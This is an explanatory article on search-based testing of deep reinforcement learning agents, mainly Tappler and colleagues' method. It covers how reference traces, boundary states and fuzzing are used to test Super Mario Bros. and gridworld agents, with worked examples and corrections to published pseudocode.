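# Search-based testing of deep reinforcement learning agents with reference traces, boundary states and fuzzing

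## How a reinforcement learning agent can be tested like a program

Search-based testing of reinforcement learning agents looks for situations in which a trained agent fails. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a driving simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually learns to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Nobody can tell whether the agent is safe by reading the network's many learned weights, so testers have to run the agent and watch what it does. Even a simple game has far more states than anyone could try, so they have to choose which ones to test. Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs, and have developed techniques for picking the inputs most likely to expose a fault. *Search-Based Testing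 of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba et al., 2022) applies several of these techniques to agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.

### Agents, environments and traces

In an example game, a character moves along a strip of cells numbered 0 to 6. It starts at cell 0 and has to reach cell 6, and cells 2 and 5 are pits. It can step one cell to the right or jump two. It earns one point for each cell it advances and loses ten for falling into a pit.

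The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Tappler and colleagues write as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R). S is a finite set of states, here the cells, s₀ is the initial state, and A is a finite set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns an action to every state.

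An episode is one run of the task, and it ends when the agent enters a terminal state. A terminal state is either a goal state, in which the agent has accomplished the task, or an unsafe state, which counts as a safety violation. On the strip, cell 6 is a goal state and the pits are unsafe states. In Super Mario Bros., losing a life is the safety violation.

A trace, τ = ⟨s₀, a₁, r₁, s₁, …, aₙ, rₙ, sₙ⟩, records each action in an episode, its reward and the state that followed. One trace that solves the strip is ⟨0, step, +1, 1, jump, +2, 3, step, +1, 4, jump, +2, 6⟩. Leaving out the states and rewards gives the action trace ⟨step, jump, step, jump⟩. The prefix τ⁻ⁱ runs up to and including state sᵢ, and the suffix τ⁺ⁱ starts at sᵢ. In the example, τ⁻² ends at cell 3. A tester can play the two actions in that prefix to put the character on cell 3, whatever the agent's policy would have done,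 and then hand control to the agent.

Two sums measure how well an episode went. The accumulated reward is the total r₁ + … + rₙ, which is 6 in the example. The return is γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the same trace has a return of about 4.56. Training aims to maximize the expected return, while the performance tests of Tappler and colleagues compare accumulated rewards.

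The Mario agents were deep Q-networks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced this method, which estimates for every state s and action a the value Q*(s, a), the highest return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A table of these values would be far too large for a video game, so a neural network approximates them. *Neural Episodic Control* (2017) describes how the network takes in pixels and outputs one value per action. The agent then takes the action with the highest value, except that with a small probability ε it acts at random to explore. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best value estimated for the next state. The Mario network took in four consecutive frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single frame does not show whether Mario is rising or falling.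 The procedure does not treat danger separately from reward, so if the network's estimate for walking on at the edge of a pit is even slightly higher than its estimate for jumping, the agent walks into the pit.

### Why an average score is weak evidence

People usually evaluate an agent by running it many times from the normal starting state and averaging the reward. This average can easily hide a death. The Mario agents earned up to 5 points per action for progress, lost some for time taken, and lost 25 for dying. An agent that netted 4 points on each of 150 actions and then died at the last obstacle would finish with 575 points, compared with 600 without the death.

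Counting failures instead of averaging rewards removes that problem, but rare failures take many episodes to measure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an evaluator needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. A carmaker that can tolerate one crash per 100 million miles would have to drive at least 100 million test miles. One of their simulated humanoids, trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who ran 110,000 episodes would have had a 37% chance of seeing no fall at all. When they chose starting positions using a predictor trained on earlier, less reliable versions of the agent, they typically needed only 33 episodes to find a failure, which is a good argument for searching for failures rather than sampling episodes at random.

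Random sampling is still useful for finding fairly common failures. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random configurations for each of three agents and measured failure rates of 1.1% for a car climbing out of a valley, 1.6% for a two-legged walker and 7.2% for a simulated self-driving car. A thousand runs are enough to find failures this common, but they would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the humanoid's fall.

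Where the test runs begin also matters. If an agent always jumps over the first pit from the same spot, its runs don't show what it would do from a slightly worse one. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides states into three kinds: on-policy states, which the agent reaches by following its own policy; off-policy states, which it would reach by choosing other actions; and unreachable states, which only a change to the simulator can produce. Scores from runs that begin at the usual start cover little beyond the on-policy states.

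In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control simulated bodies and started each one in the middle of other agents' successful runs. On a humanoid body, agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, failed in 3.9% of ordinary runs, but they failed from 81.6% of the states they took over from other PPO agents, which differed only in the random seed used for training. Those states were recoverable, since the agents that had reached them rarely went on to fail. Lan and colleagues found that each agent balanced in its own fixed posture and often could not get back to it from another agent's posture. The gap depends heavily on the task. With a four-legged body, which is hard to tip over, failure rates after a takeover stayed between about 2% and 10%.

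Chance makes any single run even weaker evidence. Suppose that on the strip every jump falls one cell short with probability 0.1. The best possible policy then reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so nearly one run in five ends in a pit through no fault of the agent. Chance can also hide a fault. If an agent fails a certain test one time in ten, ten runs of that test will all pass with probability 0.35. Tappler and colleagues therefore ran every test case repeatedly and reported the share of runs that failed. Repetition did not settle every case, since in one experiment a test exposed a failure when they ran it in a small batch but not when they ran it again as part of a larger one.

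In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) instead removed chance from the test. Each test case pairs a state with a key that fixes every random draw in the simulator. A policy that normally picks its actions at random has to take its most likely action instead. This makes the result exactly repeatable, but the test covers only one of the many courses of events that could follow from that state. Neither solution has eliminated the problem. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026), a review of 49 studies, still lists inconsistent fault detection caused by chance among the field's four main challenges.

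### What the method takes from software testing

In software testing, a test case consists of an input, the conditions for running it and the expected result. A test suite is a collection of test cases. For an agent, Kang and colleagues describe the input as an environment configuration or an initial state from which the agent starts making decisions. Tappler and colleagues use an action trace as the input. The tester plays the actions in the trace from the start of the game, and the agent's policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps.

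A test also needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the agent passed. Finding one is often the hard part. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, note that a thousand generated inputs are of little help if nobody knows what the program should do with them. The oracle for safety is simple. The test fails if the agent enters an unsafe state within the allotted steps. Performance has no such rule, because nobody knows the highest reward that a player could have collected from an arbitrary point in a Mario level. The 2022 method therefore needs a benchmark for performance, and most of its second half goes into creating one.

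Depth-first search explores choices systematically by following one branch as far as it goes and, when the branch fails, backing up to the last choice that still has an untried option. On the strip, with reliable jumps, a search that always tries a step first moves to cell 1, steps into the pit, backs up to cell 1, jumps to cell 3, steps to cell 4, steps into the second pit, backs up to cell 4 and jumps to the goal. The search has found a solution and two places, cells 1 and 4, where it had to back out of a fatal move. Engineers also use systematic search on ordinary programs. Java PathFinder, a NASA tool described in Mehhtz's *JAVA PathFinder*, in theory runs a Java program in all possible ways, and it reports the whole execution that led to an error. From their own search, Tappler and colleagues keep the solution as the reference trace and places like cells 1 and 4 as boundary states, where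 one action can make failure unavoidable.

The term "boundary state" comes from boundary value testing. Programs often fail at the edge of a range, so testers try values near the edge first. If a shop gives a discount from the age of 65, a tester tries 64, 65 and 66 before 30. For an agent, the boundary is between states from which it can still avoid failure and states from which it cannot.

Combinatorial testing deals with faults that appear only when several conditions coincide. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical, but covering every pair can take few tests. For an application that has to run on 72 possible platforms, 10 tests are enough to cover every pair of components at least once. In one NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the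 failures, and combinations of at most two values accounted for 93%. The counterpart for an agent is a short combination of actions just before a boundary state. However, the NASA figures come from conventional software, and an agent's failures may not depend on such short combinations.

Fuzzing tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs, including ones that its developers did not expect. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) trace the word to 1990, when Miller and others used it for a program that fed random characters to another program. Many later fuzzers start from a seed, a well-formed input, and modify it to produce test cases. Most fuzzing of agents, like fuzzing of programs, aims to find failures. The tools that Kang and colleagues compared alter the starting conditions until the agent crashes. Tappler and colleagues instead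 use the reference trace as a seed and mutate it to find many other good ways of playing the level, which provide the missing standard for judging the agent's performance.

### The two questions and the four steps

Tappler and colleagues ask whether a trained agent avoids safety violations and whether it performs well from a wide variety of states. The evidence on both questions, for their method and competing ones, comes from networks trained for single tasks in simulators.

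The method first uses a depth-first search to find a reference trace and the boundary states along it. The testers then replay prefixes of the reference trace to bring the agent to states at or near the boundary, and count how often its policy ends in an unsafe state. Next, a genetic algorithm evolves fuzz traces from the reference trace, favouring high reward and newly visited states. Finally, the testers replay prefixes of the fuzz traces to bring the agent to many different points in the task, and compare the average reward it collects from there with the average that the fuzz traces collect.

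None of this requires access to the network's internals, but the testers need an environment that they can run at will. Tappler and colleagues add that they need no exact information about its states, only whether a run completed the task, completed part of it or violated safety. That seems to slightly understate the requirements, since a search that counts newly visited states must be able to tell states apart.

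## Reference traces and the search that finds them

All the later steps depend on the reference trace. It must end in a goal state, but it may be slow and collect little reward. The search that finds it never runs the agent under test, so one trace can be used to test many agents.

### The algorithm

The search in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Algorithm 1, keeps three records. V_S lists every state that the search has visited, in order, and V_A lists the actions that led to them. The set Explored holds the states on which the search has given up. At the start, V_S contains only s₀ and the other two are empty. The search then applies the function DFS (for depth-first search) to s₀, and DFS calls itself on each new state:

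```
DFS(s):
  if s is unsafe:  add s to Explored; return
  if s is a goal:  success ← true; return
  for each action a:
    repeat rep times:
      sample a next state s′ from P(s, a)
      if s′ is not in V_S:
        append a to V_A and s′ to V_S
        DFS(s′)
        if success: return
  add s to Explored
```

When the search enters an unsafe state, it adds that state to Explored and backs up to the previous state, where it continues with the next repetition or the next action. If every action from a state fails, the search adds that state to Explored too and backs up one state further. The search stops when it enters a goal state.

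The version above corrects two slips in the published pseudocode. The published version appends s to V_S, but the paper's own example requires s′. Its loops also do not stop after success. Taken literally, it could add stray states to the trace after the goal.

The check that s′ is not yet in V_S detects cycles. In the strip game, where a character crosses cells 0 to 6 with pits at 2 and 5, all moves go right, so no cycle can occur. If the character could also step left, the search might move between cells 0 and 1 forever without the check. Because the search never deletes anything from V_S, it also never re-enters a state that it abandoned on another branch. In a deterministic task, this saves work and loses no solution. In a stochastic task, the search may abandon a state after unlucky samples and never try it again. A state can also end up in Explored only because all its moves led back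 to states already in V_S, even if nothing dangerous is nearby.

After a success, the algorithm goes through V_S from front to back and skips every state in Explored. It adds each remaining state to the reference trace, together with the action that led there and the reward for the move. The search itself does not use rewards. In the same pass, the algorithm marks a state as a boundary state if the next entry in V_S is in Explored, which means the search took a failing branch from that state before it found the right one.

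The paper illustrates this with a run that has two actions, a and b, and eleven states, numbered in the order the search visits them.

| State | Action that led to it | In Explored? |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (start) | no |
| s₁ | a | no |
| s₂ | a | yes |
| s₃ | b | yes |
| s₄ | a | yes |
| s₅ | b | yes |
| s₆ | b | no |
| s₇ | a | no |
| s₈ | a | yes |
| s₉ | b | yes |
| s₁₀ | b | no (goal) |

From s₀, action a leads to s₁, and a again leads to s₂. The search finds no path to the goal through s₂, s₃, s₄ or s₅, so it backs up to s₁. Action b then leads to s₆, and a leads to s₇. From s₇, the search again tries a first, but finds no path through s₈ or s₉. It backs up to s₇, tries b and reaches the goal, s₁₀. Leaving out the states in Explored gives the reference trace ⟨s₀, a, s₁, b, s₆, a, s₇, b, s₁₀⟩, with rewards omitted. The search visits ten states after the start to find this four-action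 solution. It marks s₁ and s₇ as boundary states.

### How often to repeat an action

In a random environment, the same action can have several outcomes, and a search that tried each action once would see only one of them. Algorithm 1 therefore repeats every action rep times. Suppose that an outcome has probability p. A single try misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. To see the outcome at least once with confidence c, the search needs

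(1 − p)ᵏ ≤ 1 − c, or k log(1 − p) ≤ log(1 − c).

Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient number of tries is therefore

rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. For p, the tester takes the smallest probability above zero of any transition in the task. With c = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 21.9, so the search needs 22 repetitions. With c = 0.99 and p = 0.01 it needs 459, and with two actions to try, that makes 918 samples in every state that it explores fully.

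*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* says that 22 repetitions give 90% confidence that the search has visited any reachable state, which is too strong because the 90% applies to one rare outcome. Suppose there are ten such outcomes, all independent, each with a 10% chance of occurring per try, and the search gives each 22 tries. It sees any particular one with probability 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90, but all ten with probability only about 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

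A modest number of extra repetitions would fix this. If p is 0.1, ten outcomes require 44 tries each for 90% confidence of seeing them all, and a thousand outcomes require 87. But the tester has to know p and roughly how many rare outcomes there are, and someone who can only run the simulator usually knows neither. If the tester assumes p is 0.1 and it is really 0.01, 22 tries will reveal the outcome only about one time in five.

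Missing a possible outcome does little harm when searching for a trace, since any solution will do. It matters more when searching for danger, because an action that is fatal one time in a hundred will look safe if the fatal outcome never occurs during the search.

### Merging states and leaving out actions

The cycle check works only if the search can recognise a state it has already visited. A Mario level has a running clock, and if the state includes the clock, no state ever repeats. Mario could then run against a pipe for minutes without the search detecting a cycle. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends state abstraction, which means treating similar states as one, for example by leaving out the elapsed time. The search then backtracks as soon as Mario stops making progress, and it doesn't explore the same stretch of the level again just because he reached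 it a second later.

An abstraction can merge too many states. Whether Mario clears a pit depends on his speed. If the abstraction kept only his position, the search might fail at the edge of a pit with a slow Mario, arrive there later with a fast one, treat the two as the same state and miss the solution.

The abstraction should also not depend on the agent. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that merges states if the agent's value estimates for every action are nearly the same in each. This suits STARLA because it looks for failures of one particular agent. It would work poorly for finding a reference trace, because an agent that hasn't learned to notice a pit might give the edge of the pit the same values as safe ground, and the search would then merge the two.

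Leaving out actions saves even more work. The search for the Mario traces used two moves, running fast to the right and jumping to the right, although some of the agents had more. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 actions with two moves (2²⁰) and about 95 trillion with five (5²⁰). The two moves are enough for most levels, and every agent could make both, so the same trace could be used for all the agents.

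Two years later, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, applied the search to gridworlds, small worlds of square fields with doors, keys and lava. Of the six available actions (turning left, turning right, moving forward, picking up, putting down and unlocking), they kept only those sufficient to reach the goal. They describe their approach as working "without requiring any expert knowledge", which is a slight overstatement because somebody had to know which actions would suffice.

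### Getting back to an earlier state

In the pseudocode, the search samples from P(s, a) as if it could return the game to state s at any time. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* does not explain how it does this. The search could save a copy of the simulator's state at every point on the current branch and load the right copy when backing up, or it could restart the game and replay the actions that led to s.

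Existing software can save and restore game states. nes-py, an emulator that runs Nintendo games for reinforcement learning, has commands for backing up and restoring its state. plangym, a library that can wrap the Mario environment used in the 2024 experiments, has functions for reading and setting the complete state. Loading a saved state also takes much less computation than replaying the actions that led to it. After 300 actions, near the end of a level, trying two moves 22 times each by replay would take more than 13,000 game steps for a single state.

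Either way, the method needs a simulator, because it has to return to an earlier state and try a different action, and nobody can put a real car back to the moment before it skidded.

Another weakness of replay is that a fixed sequence of actions does not adjust to what has happened so far. This also affects the later tests, which replay prefixes of traces. Suppose that each step on the strip has a 10% chance of slipping and leaving the character where it was, while jumps always work. The reference trace is ⟨step, jump, step, jump⟩. If the first step slips, the character is still at cell 0, and the jump meant to carry it from cell 1 to cell 3 lands it in the pit at cell 2. A slip at cell 3 is also fatal. The replay therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas a policy that chose each action from the cell number and stepped again after a slip would always reach the goal.

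The longer a replay is, the more likely it is to diverge from the original run. If each action has a 99% chance of going as it did in the original run, a replay of 300 actions matches that run all the way through only about 5% of the time.

Repeating actions during the search can produce a solution that depends on luck, because the search accepts the first outcome that leads to a goal, however unlikely that outcome was. A trace that needs three outcomes with probability 0.1 each will work about once in a thousand replays. Algorithm 1 does not check for this, but testers could replay the finished trace several times and search again if it rarely works.

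Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues had the same difficulty in *First return, then explore* (2020) with action sequences for Atari games, which their program, Go-Explore, found by restoring saved states. They called the sequences "brittle", so they used them as demonstrations to train a policy. They added randomness to the game during training so that the policy learned to recover when something went differently.

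### Tasks that a blind search can solve

Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues reported the search times for four Mario levels and four gridworlds. They also trained a double deep Q-network on each task in the usual way.

| Task | Search (seconds) | Ordinary training (hours) | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario 1-1 | 7.89 | 25.2 | learned |
| Mario 1-2 | 152.69 | 54.3 | hardly any progress |
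| Mario 1-3 | 75.43 | 4.3 | hardly any progress |
| Mario 1-4 | 18.47 | 13.7 | learned |
| DistShift1 | 0.04 | 2.7 | learned, but not reliably |
| LavaCrossingS9N1 | 0.06 | 1.8 | learned, but not reliably |
| UnlockPickup | 0.06 | 20.1 | not learned |
| ThreeRoomsLava | 0.13 | 13.4 | not learned |

The comparison favours the search, which has to find only one sequence of actions, while training has to produce a policy that can respond to many different states. (Training on level 1-3 was quick only because the agents kept dying early.) Even so, the difference is striking for UnlockPickup, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box. The agent did not learn to do this in 20 hours of training, but the search found a solution in 0.06 seconds. Tappler and colleagues attribute the agent's failure to sparse rewards and the need to do things in a certain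 order. Sparse rewards cannot hinder the search because it ignores rewards, and a small grid has few enough states for the search to get through them quickly.

Mario levels are much larger, but their layout helps the search. Antithesis, a software testing company, describes the game's victory screen as "at the end of a mostly-linear world". When the available moves only go right, Mario either gets further or fails, and he usually fails soon after the mistake, so a depth-first search has to undo only a few actions. The search took about 19 times as long on level 1-2, where pits and obstacles are close together, as on level 1-1, but it still finished in under three minutes.

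The search would do badly where a mistake shows up late. For example, a spacecraft might waste fuel at the start of its journey and run out 20 actions later. With two actions to choose from at each step, the search might have to try about a million continuations before it backed up far enough to correct the mistake, unless it could merge many of the states along the way. The search also needs a finite list of actions, so for tasks with continuous controls, such as a steering angle, the tester has to pick a few values and hope they are enough.

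The search also has to detect success and failure. This is easy in Mario, where levels have an end and losing a life is unmistakable, but other tasks have no natural goal. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that drives on a highway until it crashes or ten seconds pass. A tester could define the goal as ten seconds without a crash, but the state would then have to include the elapsed time so that the search could detect when the goal was reached.

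### The objection that traces are hard to find

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that a trace that solves the task may be difficult to find, and that repeatedly executing all possible actions takes a lot of computation, the amount of which depends heavily on the number of actions. The search times for Mario do not refute this, because the search had only two moves to choose from and the level was nearly linear. For a task with many useful actions and late consequences, the objection seems correct. They also object that the method works only for agents with a stochastic policy. This is wrong at least for the search, which does not use the agent's policy.

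A person can also supply the reference trace. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* suggests using human demonstrations as a basis for fuzzing where they are available. For the 2024 experiments, one of the researchers played each of the four Mario levels until there were 50 successful runs of each, so demonstrations are practical for a game like this. But a demonstration contains no failed branches, so it doesn't show where the boundary states are. To find them, the testers would still have to try other actions from the states along the demonstration, although they would no longer have to search for the goal.

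The 2022 paper also cites competitions in playing Mario and the dungeon game NetHack, where symbolic agents, which follow explicit rules or plans instead of using a neural network, performed best. This is encouraging for anyone prepared to write such a program for their own task. It is weak support for a blind search, because a program written for one game can use its author's knowledge of that game. An agent can also win a competition without finishing the game, but a reference trace has to reach the goal.

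### Other ways of finding a trace

The later steps do not require the trace to come from a depth-first search. Tappler and colleagues mention that STARLA's search could also supply traces, although the published version looks for runs in which the agent fails. Other programs already look for solutions. Murphy (2013) presented a generic method for playing Nintendo games automatically, and several stronger methods have appeared since.

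Go-Explore is probably the best suited to hard tasks. It groups states into cells. In its basic version, two moments of a game belong to the same cell if their screens look alike after drastic shrinking. An archive holds one state for each cell, together with the actions that led there. In each round, the program picks a promising cell, restores its saved state and takes random actions from there. It adds any new cells to the archive, and when it finds a better or shorter route to a known cell, it replaces the old route. The amount of shrinking matters for the same reason as in Mario. If every frame has its own cell, the program spends its time on near-duplicates, and if all frames share one cell, it cannot explore. Go-Explore adjusts the amount of shrinking as it runs.

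*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) calls this exploration phase "essentially a biased random tree search". The depth-first search in Algorithm 1 stays on a branch until it has exhausted it, while Go-Explore can leave a branch at any time and continue from another cell, so it is less likely to get stuck after a mistake with late consequences. Ecoffet and colleagues found action sequences that scored better than human players in all 55 Atari games they tried. They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a chosen shelf and received no reward until the object was there. PPO received no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves.

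However, its requirements are much the same as those of Algorithm 1. *Go-Explore* (2019) explains that returning to a cell is easiest when the world is "deterministic" and "resettable".

Fuzzers can also play Mario. An ordinary fuzzer keeps inputs that make a program execute new code, which is little help in a game because the start and end of a level run much the same code. *IJON Space Explorer* lets an analyst guide the fuzzer with an annotation in the program, usually a single line, so that it can complete Mario levels. *Nyx-Net* (2021) repeated the experiment with a fuzzer that saves a snapshot of the game just before a difficult jump and then tries only what comes after it. It solved levels 11 times as fast as IJON on average when it used snapshots most often, and four times as fast with only a single snapshot at the start. On 52 processor cores, it solved the first level in under 26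 seconds, the time a flawless human player needs to run through it once. The depth-first search later took 7.89 seconds for that level, but it had only two moves to choose from, so the times are weak evidence of which technique is better.

*Nyx-Net* also regularly completed level 2-1 by exploiting a glitch that lets Mario jump off a wall. The developers of IJON had thought the level might be impossible. This solution meets the definition of a reference trace, but testing an agent from a point where the glitch is the only way forward would require the agent to find a programming error in the game.

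Go-Explore and the fuzzers save time by not trying every action in a state before moving on. Their solutions, like human demonstrations, therefore lack a systematic record of the failed branches from which Algorithm 1 derives its boundary states.

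## Boundary states, where one action can make failure unavoidable

When Mario runs off a ledge, he loses a life only when he reaches the bottom of the pit. The player can still press buttons during the fall, but none of them will save him, so the last chance to avoid losing the life was on the ledge.

### The formal definition

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* has a separate definition for each stage of such a death. The bottom of the pit, where the episode ends, is an unsafe state. A bad state is one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. The whole fall is therefore bad, although only its end is unsafe. A boundary state is not itself bad, but some action in it can lead to a bad state. If S_B is the set of bad states, then s is a boundary state when

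s ∉ S_B, and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some action a and some s′ ∈ S_B.

The ledge is a boundary state because running on leads into the fall, while jumping does not.

With complete knowledge of a deterministic game, a tester can find these states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. In the strip game, the character can step one cell or jump two, and there are pits at cells 2 and 5. If each pit has a top, where the character is falling, and a bottom, where it dies, then the bottoms are unsafe. Every action at the top of a pit leads to the bottom, so the tops are bad too. Cells 0, 1, 3 and 4 are not bad, because one action in each continues along the route to the goal. The other action lands in a pit, so all four are boundary states.

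A state is bad only if death is certain, so a state from which the character dies 99 times in 100 even under the best policy is not bad. But any chance of reaching a bad state is enough to make a state a boundary state. If a gust of wind blows the character off a wide path one time in a million whatever action it takes, every point on that path is a boundary state. A boundary state may also have no safe action. For example, if jumps fall one cell short with probability 0.1, a step from cell 1 is always fatal and a jump is fatal one time in ten.

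*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a softer definition. It calls a state viable if some policy avoids failure for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses T and δ. If δ is 0.05, the state with a 99% risk of death is not viable. Cell 1 with unreliable jumps is not viable either, because even the best policy dies with probability 0.19 before it reaches the goal.

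### The states that the search misses

The search for the reference trace has no list of bad states, so Tappler and colleagues use a working definition of a boundary state as a state on the reference trace to which the search backtracked. The failed branch suggests that failure is close, and the rest of the trace shows that it can still be avoided. This method can miss boundary states and can also label other states as boundary states by mistake, although the 2022 paper rules out the second error by presenting the labelled states as a subset of the true boundary states.

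On the strip, a search that always tries a step first moves safely from cell 0 to cell 1, eventually reaches the goal and stops. It never tries the fatal jump from cell 0, so it does not label that cell as a boundary state. The same happens at cell 3. A search that tries a jump first misses the other two boundary states.

| Cell | Safe action | Fatal action | Labelled if the search tries steps first | Labelled if it tries jumps first |
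|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | step | jump | no | yes |
| 1 | jump | step | yes | no |
| 3 | step | jump | no | yes |
| 4 | jump | step | yes | no |

Both searches find the same reference trace, yet they have no labelled cell in common. (In the published pseudocode, the loop that assigns the labels starts at the second state of the trace, so it would never label cell 0. The accompanying description has no such exception.)

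If the simulator reports every death as the same state, "dead", the search labels only the cell where it first dies, even in a long level. The search that tries steps first will enter "dead" from cell 1 and label that cell. When it later dies from cell 4, "dead" is already on its list of visited states, so the search does not add it again. The next new state on the list after cell 4 is then the goal, so cell 4 gets no label. The tester can avoid this by recording where each death happened.

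A tester could find the missed states by going back along the finished reference trace and trying every action the search left out. With two possible moves at each step and a trace of 300 actions, this adds at most 300 branches. Most of the computing time would go into following each branch far enough to learn whether the character can still survive.

The simpler method can still give a useful sample of the boundary states. A depth-first search backs up only as far as it has to, so it labels the last state on a failing branch from which it could still find a way to the goal. If it tries running first, its labels mark places where running on would be fatal, and a badly trained agent may well run on. The number of labels is a less reliable measure of difficulty. Tappler and colleagues take the 31 test cases for Mario level 1-3, against 16 for level 1-4, as a sign that level 1-3 is harder. They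 may be right, but a search that tried actions in a different order could have produced different counts.

The 2024 paper also contains an example of states that the search missed. In a figure of ThreeRoomsLava, a gridworld with several rooms and fields of lava, lightning bolts mark some fields that Tappler and colleagues call safety-critical but "not boundary states", meaning that the search did not label them. If a single wrong move there can lead into lava, they are boundary states under the formal definition. The agent that failed tests in this gridworld tended to run into these fields. The 2024 tests include occasional random actions, partly so that they might reach such places.

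### Labels where there is no danger

The search can produce wrong labels because it also backtracks when it returns to a state it has already visited. One example is a task with three states and a goal. The only move from s₀ leads to s₁. In s₁, action a leads to s₂ and action b leads to the goal. The only move from s₂ leads back to s₁.

The search goes from s₀ to s₁, tries action a and arrives in s₂. From there it can only return to s₁, which it has already visited, so it backtracks to s₁. It then tries action b and reaches the goal. Because it backtracked to s₁, it labels s₁ as a boundary state. The label is wrong because the task has no unsafe states, and therefore no bad or boundary states.

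The search abandons a state when it cannot find a way from there to the goal, whereas a state is bad when failure is unavoidable. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a walking robot. If obstacles block the way to the robot's destination, a search would abandon the state, but the state is not bad because the robot can still stay upright indefinitely.

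Wrongly labelling harmless states as boundary states makes an agent look safer than it is. If four of ten labelled states are harmless, an agent that fails half of the tests at the other six fails only 30% of all tests.

This mistake cannot happen in a deterministic task without cycles if the search tries every available action. When the search abandons a state, each action there has led either to a new state, which it has also abandoned, or to one it visited earlier. It must already have abandoned that earlier state, because returning to a state on the current branch would close a cycle. All successors of an abandoned state are therefore abandoned. Any run from an abandoned state must end in an unsafe terminal state, because there are no cycles and the search would have stopped if it had reached a goal. Every abandoned state is thus bad, and a labelled state, which has an abandoned successor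 and a path to the goal, is a true boundary state.

Mario comes close to meeting these conditions. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* points out that moving only to the right gives the task a "DAG-like structure", so its moves almost never form a cycle. But leaving the game clock out of the state, as the paper recommends, can create cycles. For example, if the agent releases the jump button too early in front of a tall pipe, Mario drops back to where he started. The search may then abandon that branch and label the mid-air state where the agent released the button as a boundary state, although nothing there can hurt Mario.

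The proof also requires the search to use all of the agent's actions, but the Mario search used only two, running right and jumping right. It abandons a state if both end in death. An agent that can also run left might escape an approaching enemy, in which case the state is not bad for that agent. The extra action can also create boundary states that the search never looks for, such as a spot just to the right of a pit.

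In gridworlds, cycles are unavoidable if the agent can turn around. One of the 2024 gridworlds, UnlockPickup, has no lava and, as Tappler and colleagues note, no safety-critical states, so any state the search labelled safety-critical there would have been labelled wrongly.

A tester can remove these labels in a deterministic task if the search records every move it tries. An abandoned state is not bad if the recorded moves lead from it back to the reference trace or around in a loop, because the agent could then avoid failure. In the three-state example, s₂ leads back to s₁, so s₂ is not bad and s₁ loses its label. This check requires no further simulator steps.

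Chance causes both kinds of error. Suppose the only move from a state leads safely towards the goal nine times in ten and into a pit one time in ten. This is a boundary state, but in nine out of ten searches the first try goes well, and the search continues to the goal without repeating the move. The 22 repetitions that the paper recommends for a smallest probability of 0.1 don't help, because the search makes them only after earlier tries have failed.

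The search can also make the opposite error and label a state that is not a boundary state. Suppose action a leads from s₁ to s₂, while b leads from s₁ to the goal. The only action in s₂ leads to death nine times in ten and otherwise to the goal. Since death is not certain from s₂, s₂ is not bad and s₁ is not a boundary state. If the search tries a first, there is about a 10% chance that all 22 tries from s₂ end in death. The search then abandons s₂ and wrongly labels s₁ a boundary state. This does little harm, since going to s₂ would be a serious mistake anyway.

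### Dead ends, inevitable collisions and viability

Researchers in other fields have studied bad states under several names. In reinforcement learning, a common one is "dead end". Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use it for a state from which the agent eventually reaches an undesired terminal state whatever it does, which makes it a bad state that is not yet unsafe. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calls such a state "unrecoverable".

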